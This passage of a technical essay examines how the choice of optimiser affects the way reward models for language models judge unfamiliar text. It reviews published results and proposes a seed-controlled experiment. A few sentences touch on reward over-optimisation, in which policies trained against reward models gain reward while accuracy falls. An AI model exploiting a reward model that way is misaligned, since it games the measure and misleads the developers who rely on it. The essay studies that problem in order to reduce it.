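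The learning-rate schedule is a more serious mismatch. For a network whose output grows as the L-th power of its parameters, Gronich and Vardi require a learning rate that falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), where t is training time, but whose sum over time is infinite, so that training can move the weights arbitrarily far. A rate of 1/t meets both conditions for any L above 1. A constant rate fails the first condition, and a rate that falls to zero at a planned end fails the second. In the example above, a steady decline to zero would halve the distance AdamW can move each weight.

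### The pretrained start

The linear theorems allow any starting point, so pretraining alone doesn't invalidate them, but it does change how some optimisers behave. Under p-GD with p = 3, for example, a weight of 0.002 moves ten times as far as a weight of 0.02 when the loss has the same slope in both. If no weight moves much during fine-tuning, these relative step sizes barely change, and p-GD amounts to gradient descent in which each weight has its own fixed learning rate.

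In a randomly initialised network, these learning rates would be unrelated to what the weights compute, so their effects might largely average out. In a pretrained network, a weight's size may reflect its role. The choice of p could then affect how the reward model scores unfamiliar text even in a very wide network, where it might otherwise make little difference.

A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it started from. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank responses from its own base model, or from closely related models, higher than other reward models did. This held across different preference datasets.

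The choice of optimiser in pretraining may interact with the choice in fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that language models forget less of their pretraining when fine-tuned with the optimiser used in pretraining. These models did at least as well on the new task as models fine-tuned with a different optimiser or with LoRA. Liu and colleagues propose that each optimiser affects the network's internal activations in its own way during pretraining, so later updates need a matching structure to preserve what the model has learned.

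Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (October 2026) tested the interaction more thoroughly in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. They pretrained language models with 1.2 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on example conversations. In each stage they used AdamW, Muon or one of five random mixtures of the two, and they repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming for the models trained with unmixed optimisers. It includes a second set of models pretrained on eight times as much text.

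| Pretraining text | Pretraining optimiser | Fine-tuning with AdamW | Fine-tuning with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion tokens | AdamW | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| 24 billion tokens | Muon | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| 193 billion tokens | AdamW | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| 193 billion tokens | Muon | 24.7 | 27.6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can choose the fine-tuning optimiser largely independently of the pretraining optimiser. Their results with less pretraining support this, because Muon improved fine-tuning by a similar amount whether the model was pretrained with Muon or AdamW. With more pretraining, though, Muon's advantage was 2.9 points for the model pretrained with Muon and disappeared for the one pretrained with AdamW. The standard deviations were at most 0.4 points, but they measure only variation between fine-tuning seeds, not between pretraining runs.

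They also fine-tuned six public models with up to 14 billion parameters, all pretrained with AdamW. Muon had the higher average for five of them, but most differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the two optimisers performed about equally well.

Zhao and colleagues also continued pretraining on the same kind of text. Switching optimisers seemed harmful at first, but the harm disappeared once they tuned the learning rate separately for each combination. Without this tuning, a difference between two reward models could also come from a badly chosen learning rate.

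Matching optimisers reduced forgetting when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on conversations, but brought no consistent gain on the benchmarks. Forgetting could matter more for a reward model, which has to draw on what the language model learned in pretraining to judge unfamiliar text. A mismatched optimiser might change the reward model's scores on such text without reducing its accuracy on familiar preferences.

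## Could a developer steer a reward model by choosing its optimiser, and how would one test it?

To steer a reward model by choosing its optimiser, a developer would have to know in advance how the optimiser changes the scores of unfamiliar text, and that change would have to be larger than the differences caused by changing the random seed. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for reward models. Some researchers want the field to design optimisers that produce particular kinds of solution, and they have promising results on other tasks. But developers already have more direct ways to change a reward model's judgements, with measured benefits.

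### The case for steering

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should design optimisers for properties such as sparsity or resistance to forgetting, even if training becomes slower. Researchers usually judge an optimiser by how quickly it lowers the loss, but the training procedure also determines which functions a network can reach, out of all those its architecture can represent. The argument applies especially to fine-tuning, because a developer who starts from a pretrained model can't easily change its architecture but can change the optimiser.

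One of their examples is Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the slopes of others, whereas Adam rescales each weight's step separately. They trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They tuned each optimiser separately and averaged the results over ten seeds. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their hidden representations used fewer dimensions.

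Pascanu and colleagues' other example is a rule that favours sparse solutions. It multiplies each weight's slope by |w|^β, with β above zero, so small weights hardly move. For β between 0 and 1 and infinitely small steps, this is p-GD with p = 2 − β. They derived the rule from an earlier method that replaces each weight with a power of an adjustable parameter. The evidence that the rule produces sparse networks comes from that earlier method. They present both examples as thought experiments.

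Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, built an optimiser that favours solutions where the gradients from different data sources agree. Language models learn from sources such as web pages, code and mathematics, and the weights that best suit one source may be far from those that best suit another. Nexus takes several small steps, each on a randomly chosen source, and passes the total movement to an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW as if it were a gradient. A model with 3 billion parameters reached almost the same pretraining loss as with the standard method, but its loss on out-of-distribution text was 0.012 lower and its accuracy on school mathematics improved by 15 percent.

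This is the strongest evidence for steering in language models, because the training losses were nearly equal. The supporting theorem assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training sources. If a preference dataset combines many sources, that assumption might hold for some new topics, but it probably doesn't hold for responses that a search selects because the reward model scores them too highly.

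*Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) provides a closer analogue of preference data. Networks learned to classify individual images using only counts for groups of images. In 28 pairs of runs, SGD and Adam started from the same network, used the same batches and matched every training count. Their results still differed on a median of 90 of the 1,024 training labels, and their accuracy on new images differed by a median of 4.1 percentage points. The optimiser can therefore affect how a network labels images when the training counts don't determine the labels, but these results don't show that a developer could predict which optimiser would do better.

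### No geometry suits all data

*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) works out when one geometry generalises better than another in linear regression with more features than examples. It compares gradient descent with a form of natural gradient descent that rescales the gradient using the features' covariance across all data, not just the training examples. A fixed rescaling like this amounts to mirror descent with a quadratic potential.

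In the running example, suppose the two features vary independently around zero across all text, with variances of 1 and 4. Natural gradient descent divides each slope by that feature's variance and ends at (0.5, 0.25), while gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.4). The table gives each method's average squared error on new text for three possible true rules that all fit the training example.

| True weights | Gradient descent | Natural gradient descent |
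|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| (0.333, 0.333) | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| (1, 0) | 1.28 | 0.50 |

Gradient descent does better when the true weights are equal, and natural gradient descent does better when only the less variable feature matters. Errors in the training label also favour natural gradient descent. If the label's error has variance s², it adds 0.68s² to gradient descent's average error and 0.50s² to natural gradient descent's. With equal true weights, natural gradient descent therefore does better once s exceeds one third.

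Amari and colleagues proved general versions of these results. Among a broad class of fixed rescalings, natural gradient descent minimises the error caused by noisy labels and also has an advantage when the model can't represent the true rule. For the remaining error, the best rescaling depends on how the true weights are distributed, which a developer usually doesn't know. The researchers found the same trends in small image networks, using up to 100,000 unlabelled examples to estimate the rescaling.

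Disagreement among raters does not necessarily favour natural gradient descent for reward models, because stopping early also reduces the effect of noise and can restore gradient descent's advantage. These results concern new data of the same kind as the training data. For unfamiliar text, the developer would also have to guess how the features vary in that text.

The better of two practical optimisers can also change with scale. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that beyond a certain amount of pretraining text, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon, even though Muon reaches a lower pretraining loss. The reversal comes earlier for larger models. Zhao and colleagues did not see a reversal in their comparison, where Muon pretraining still led after 193 billion tokens.

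### From a norm to a judgement about text

An optimiser favours weights that are small in some norm. To use this to get a reward model that values accuracy over length, for example, a developer would need to know how the network's weights represent accuracy and length. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers still match training methods to datasets largely by trial and error, and most measures of a solution's simplicity are too coarse to help.

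A developer may succeed in changing a network's internals yet barely change its answers. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. With ordinary Adam, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer accounted for most of the layer's output, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. When they gave every neuron an equally large gradient before Adam's update, the number rose to 254. Deleting neurons then did less harm to the network, but it later learned subtraction at roughly half the speed. Both networks still used the same method of addition, and their test accuracies were 99.8 and 97.6 percent.

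A norm may also fail to explain why an optimiser does well. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) constructs convex problems that SGD provably learns. In one of them, for any penalty in a very general class, many other solutions have the same training loss and penalty as SGD's. An arbitrary choice among those solutions isn't guaranteed to predict well on new data. The problems are artificial, so they show only that a developer can't always infer performance from a norm.

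Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that biases are hard to choose by hand, but argue that every training procedure has some bias anyway, so researchers should understand and use it. That is a good reason to study optimisers, but it doesn't tell a developer which one to choose for a particular reward model.

The missing labels are a harder problem. In the running example, the reward model prefers one response in the new pair (2, −1) with p = 1.5 and the other with p = 3, and nothing in the training data shows which is right. The developer could ask raters, but could then add their answer to the training data instead of choosing an optimiser to match it.

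Labels might be more useful if the developer used them only to choose among a few optimisers and the best choice was also best on other text. But this would still take many labels. Suppose two reward models rank 20 percent of unfamiliar pairs differently, and one is 3 percentage points more accurate. The developer would need about 900 labelled pairs for the expected difference in accuracy to be twice its standard error.

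### More direct ways to change the scores

Developers can add a penalty to the loss instead of relying on an optimiser's implicit bias. In a linear model with a finite target, the penalty can be a small multiple of a potential, and any suitable optimiser can minimise the total. As the multiple shrinks, the result approaches the perfect fit that mirror descent would reach using the same potential and starting at the potential's lowest point. Pascanu and colleagues doubt that a standard penalty can exactly reproduce their sparsity rule in deep networks, because the rule changes which weights can easily move during training.

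A penalty can also act on the hidden representation, which is easier to connect to text. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) kept the language model's word-prediction layer and trained it to reproduce the preferred responses while the reward layer learned to score them. This makes training less likely to discard what the model needs to write text. The table gives percentage accuracies for reward models trained from the same 2-billion-parameter language model on 400,000 pairs.

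| Reward model | Familiar pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| With text-generation penalty | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| Frozen language model | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |

The penalty raised accuracy by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment, which tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but by only 1.1 points on pairs similar to the training data. It may also preserve the base model's bias towards particular words.

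Changing the data addresses the ambiguity itself. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to make them better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. They also attached pairs of responses to unrelated questions and labelled each pair a tie. Neither response answers the new question, so the reward model learns not to favour one for its length or style. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 79.1 to 85.5 percent for a Bradley-Terry model with 9 billion parameters. Most of the gain was on safety, where accuracy rose from 69.3 to 84.1 percent, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell by a percentage point. Some of the gain may have come from the rewriting model's knowledge rather than from separating the features.

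The running example shows why adding such pairs can do more than changing the optimiser. Suppose the developer adds a tie for the pair (2, −1). The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so every optimiser that minimises the total loss ends with a gap of zero for this pair. This removes the optimiser's influence in the only direction that the original pair left open. Real networks have far too many open directions to cover them all, but the developer can cover the ones that matter most.

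A developer can use an ensemble of reward models without guessing which features matter. Eisenstein and colleagues selected the best of up to 64 Reddit summaries using either one reward model or the average score of five. A larger reward model then compared the selected summaries with ordinary ones. The selected summary won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that differed in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90 percent with five that differed in their pretraining seeds.

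An ensemble can't correct errors that all its members share, however many members it has. Adding members does help if their errors average out to zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the remaining loss of quality then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so quadrupling the ensemble halves that loss. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language models judged solutions to mathematics problems, and training against their combined judgement still ended with rising rewards and falling accuracy.

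Training the reward models in an ensemble with different optimisers might make their errors less alike, and the developer would not need to know which optimiser was best. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) offers some support for this. It traces a path through weight space from a language model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. On unfamiliar text, models along the path had a lower loss than the corresponding weighted average of the two endpoints' losses, while on familiar text their loss was slightly higher. Their loss on unfamiliar text was not necessarily lower than that of the better endpoint, and a path between two models trained with the same optimiser but different seeds might show the same pattern.

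### A decisive experiment

The design below is a new proposal, not a published protocol. It tests whether changing the optimiser shifts a reward model's scores on unfamiliar text more than changing the random seed does, and whether that shift is predictable.

All runs start from one pretrained checkpoint with 1 to 3 billion parameters and use the same preference pairs. The optimisers are p-GD with p = 1.5, 2 and 3, AdamW, and Muon (with AdamW for the reward layer). Each optimiser is run with the same ten seeds. A seed fixes the order of the pairs and the reward layer's starting weights, so the five runs that share a seed differ only in their optimiser and its settings. This makes 50 runs, fewer than half as many as the reward models Malik and colleagues trained for RewardBench 2.

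Each optimiser needs its own search for a learning rate. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muon's best rate for an 8-billion-parameter model was about a third of AdamW's, and Muon's results worsened sharply above it. The experimenter saves each model often during training and compares versions that have equal loss on held-out pairs that resemble the training data. Overconfidence alone can raise this loss, so before comparing them, the experimenter multiplies each model's scores by the constant that gives the lowest held-out loss. Their training losses should also be close.

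Plain gradient descent may not reach the required loss in a transformer, and other values of p may fail too. If so, the experimenter can match the models at a higher loss that all of them reach. The experimenter could also run p-GD with its potential measured from the pretrained weights instead of zero, since the ordinary version may amount to a fixed learning rate for each weight.

Every reward model then scores the same collection of responses, 16 for each prompt. The collection includes familiar text, paraphrases, translations, new subjects, and responses from a language model that reinforcement learning has pushed towards high scores. There are two measurements:

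- the Spearman correlation between two models' rankings of the 16 responses, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones
- the share of prompts on which two models choose different best responses

Seeds alone produce a lot of disagreement, so the useful quantity is the excess. For AdamW and Muon it is

excess = D(AdamW, Muon) − ½[D(AdamW, AdamW) + D(Muon, Muon)]

where D is the average share of different choices between two models with different seeds. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, two 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed chose different Reddit summaries on about 43 percent of prompts. If that were true for both optimisers, and AdamW models disagreed with Muon models on 45 percent of prompts, the excess would be only 2 points. If they disagreed on 60 percent, it would be 17. The expected excess is zero only if both optimisers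 lead to each choice equally often on every prompt.

A linear control shows whether the measurements can detect a known effect. The experimenter freezes the language model and trains only the reward layer, starting its weights at zero. With 2,048 features and 1,000 pairs, some setting of the weights will almost certainly order every pair correctly. The experimenter can then calculate the max-margin direction for each p and check whether longer training brings p-GD's rankings closer to the ones that direction predicts. With 50,000 inconsistently labelled pairs, the differences between optimisers should disappear with enough training. Yang and colleagues' results show that a frozen language model makes a much weaker reward model, so the control can't replace the main experiment.

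The checkpoint is a possible confounder, since developers have pretrained most public models with AdamW or Adam. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found evidence that switching to Muon disrupts what such a model learned in pretraining, and that larger updates disrupt it more. The experimenter should therefore repeat the AdamW and Muon runs from a checkpoint pretrained with Muon. Zhao and colleagues separate the possible causes with the formula

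result = overall average + pretraining effect + fine-tuning effect + interaction

In their benchmark results for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the interaction was −0.2 points when both stages used AdamW and +0.2 when both used Muon. The fine-tuning effect ranged from −0.9 to +0.7. A large interaction in the reward-model experiment would suggest that the mismatch between the two stages' optimisers caused much of the difference.

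An excess near zero on unfamiliar text would count against steering, provided the linear control behaved as predicted. So would a large excess that favoured different kinds of response with each new checkpoint or preference dataset. In that case the optimiser would affect the scores, but a developer couldn't use it to get a particular result.

An excess that grows as text becomes less familiar would be evidence for steering if the same kinds of response gained each time. The p-GD runs would be especially informative because only p changes between them. If the average score gap for a type of pair rose or fell steadily from p = 1.5 to p = 3, and did so again with new data, a developer could change that gap by choosing p.

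To test whether steering is useful, and not only possible, the experimenter would need human labels for some of the unfamiliar pairs and, for comparison, a further set of AdamW runs with Yang and colleagues' penalty. If changing the optimiser improved accuracy on unfamiliar text by one point and the penalty improved it by six, the optimiser would be a poor substitute for the penalty, though a developer could use both.
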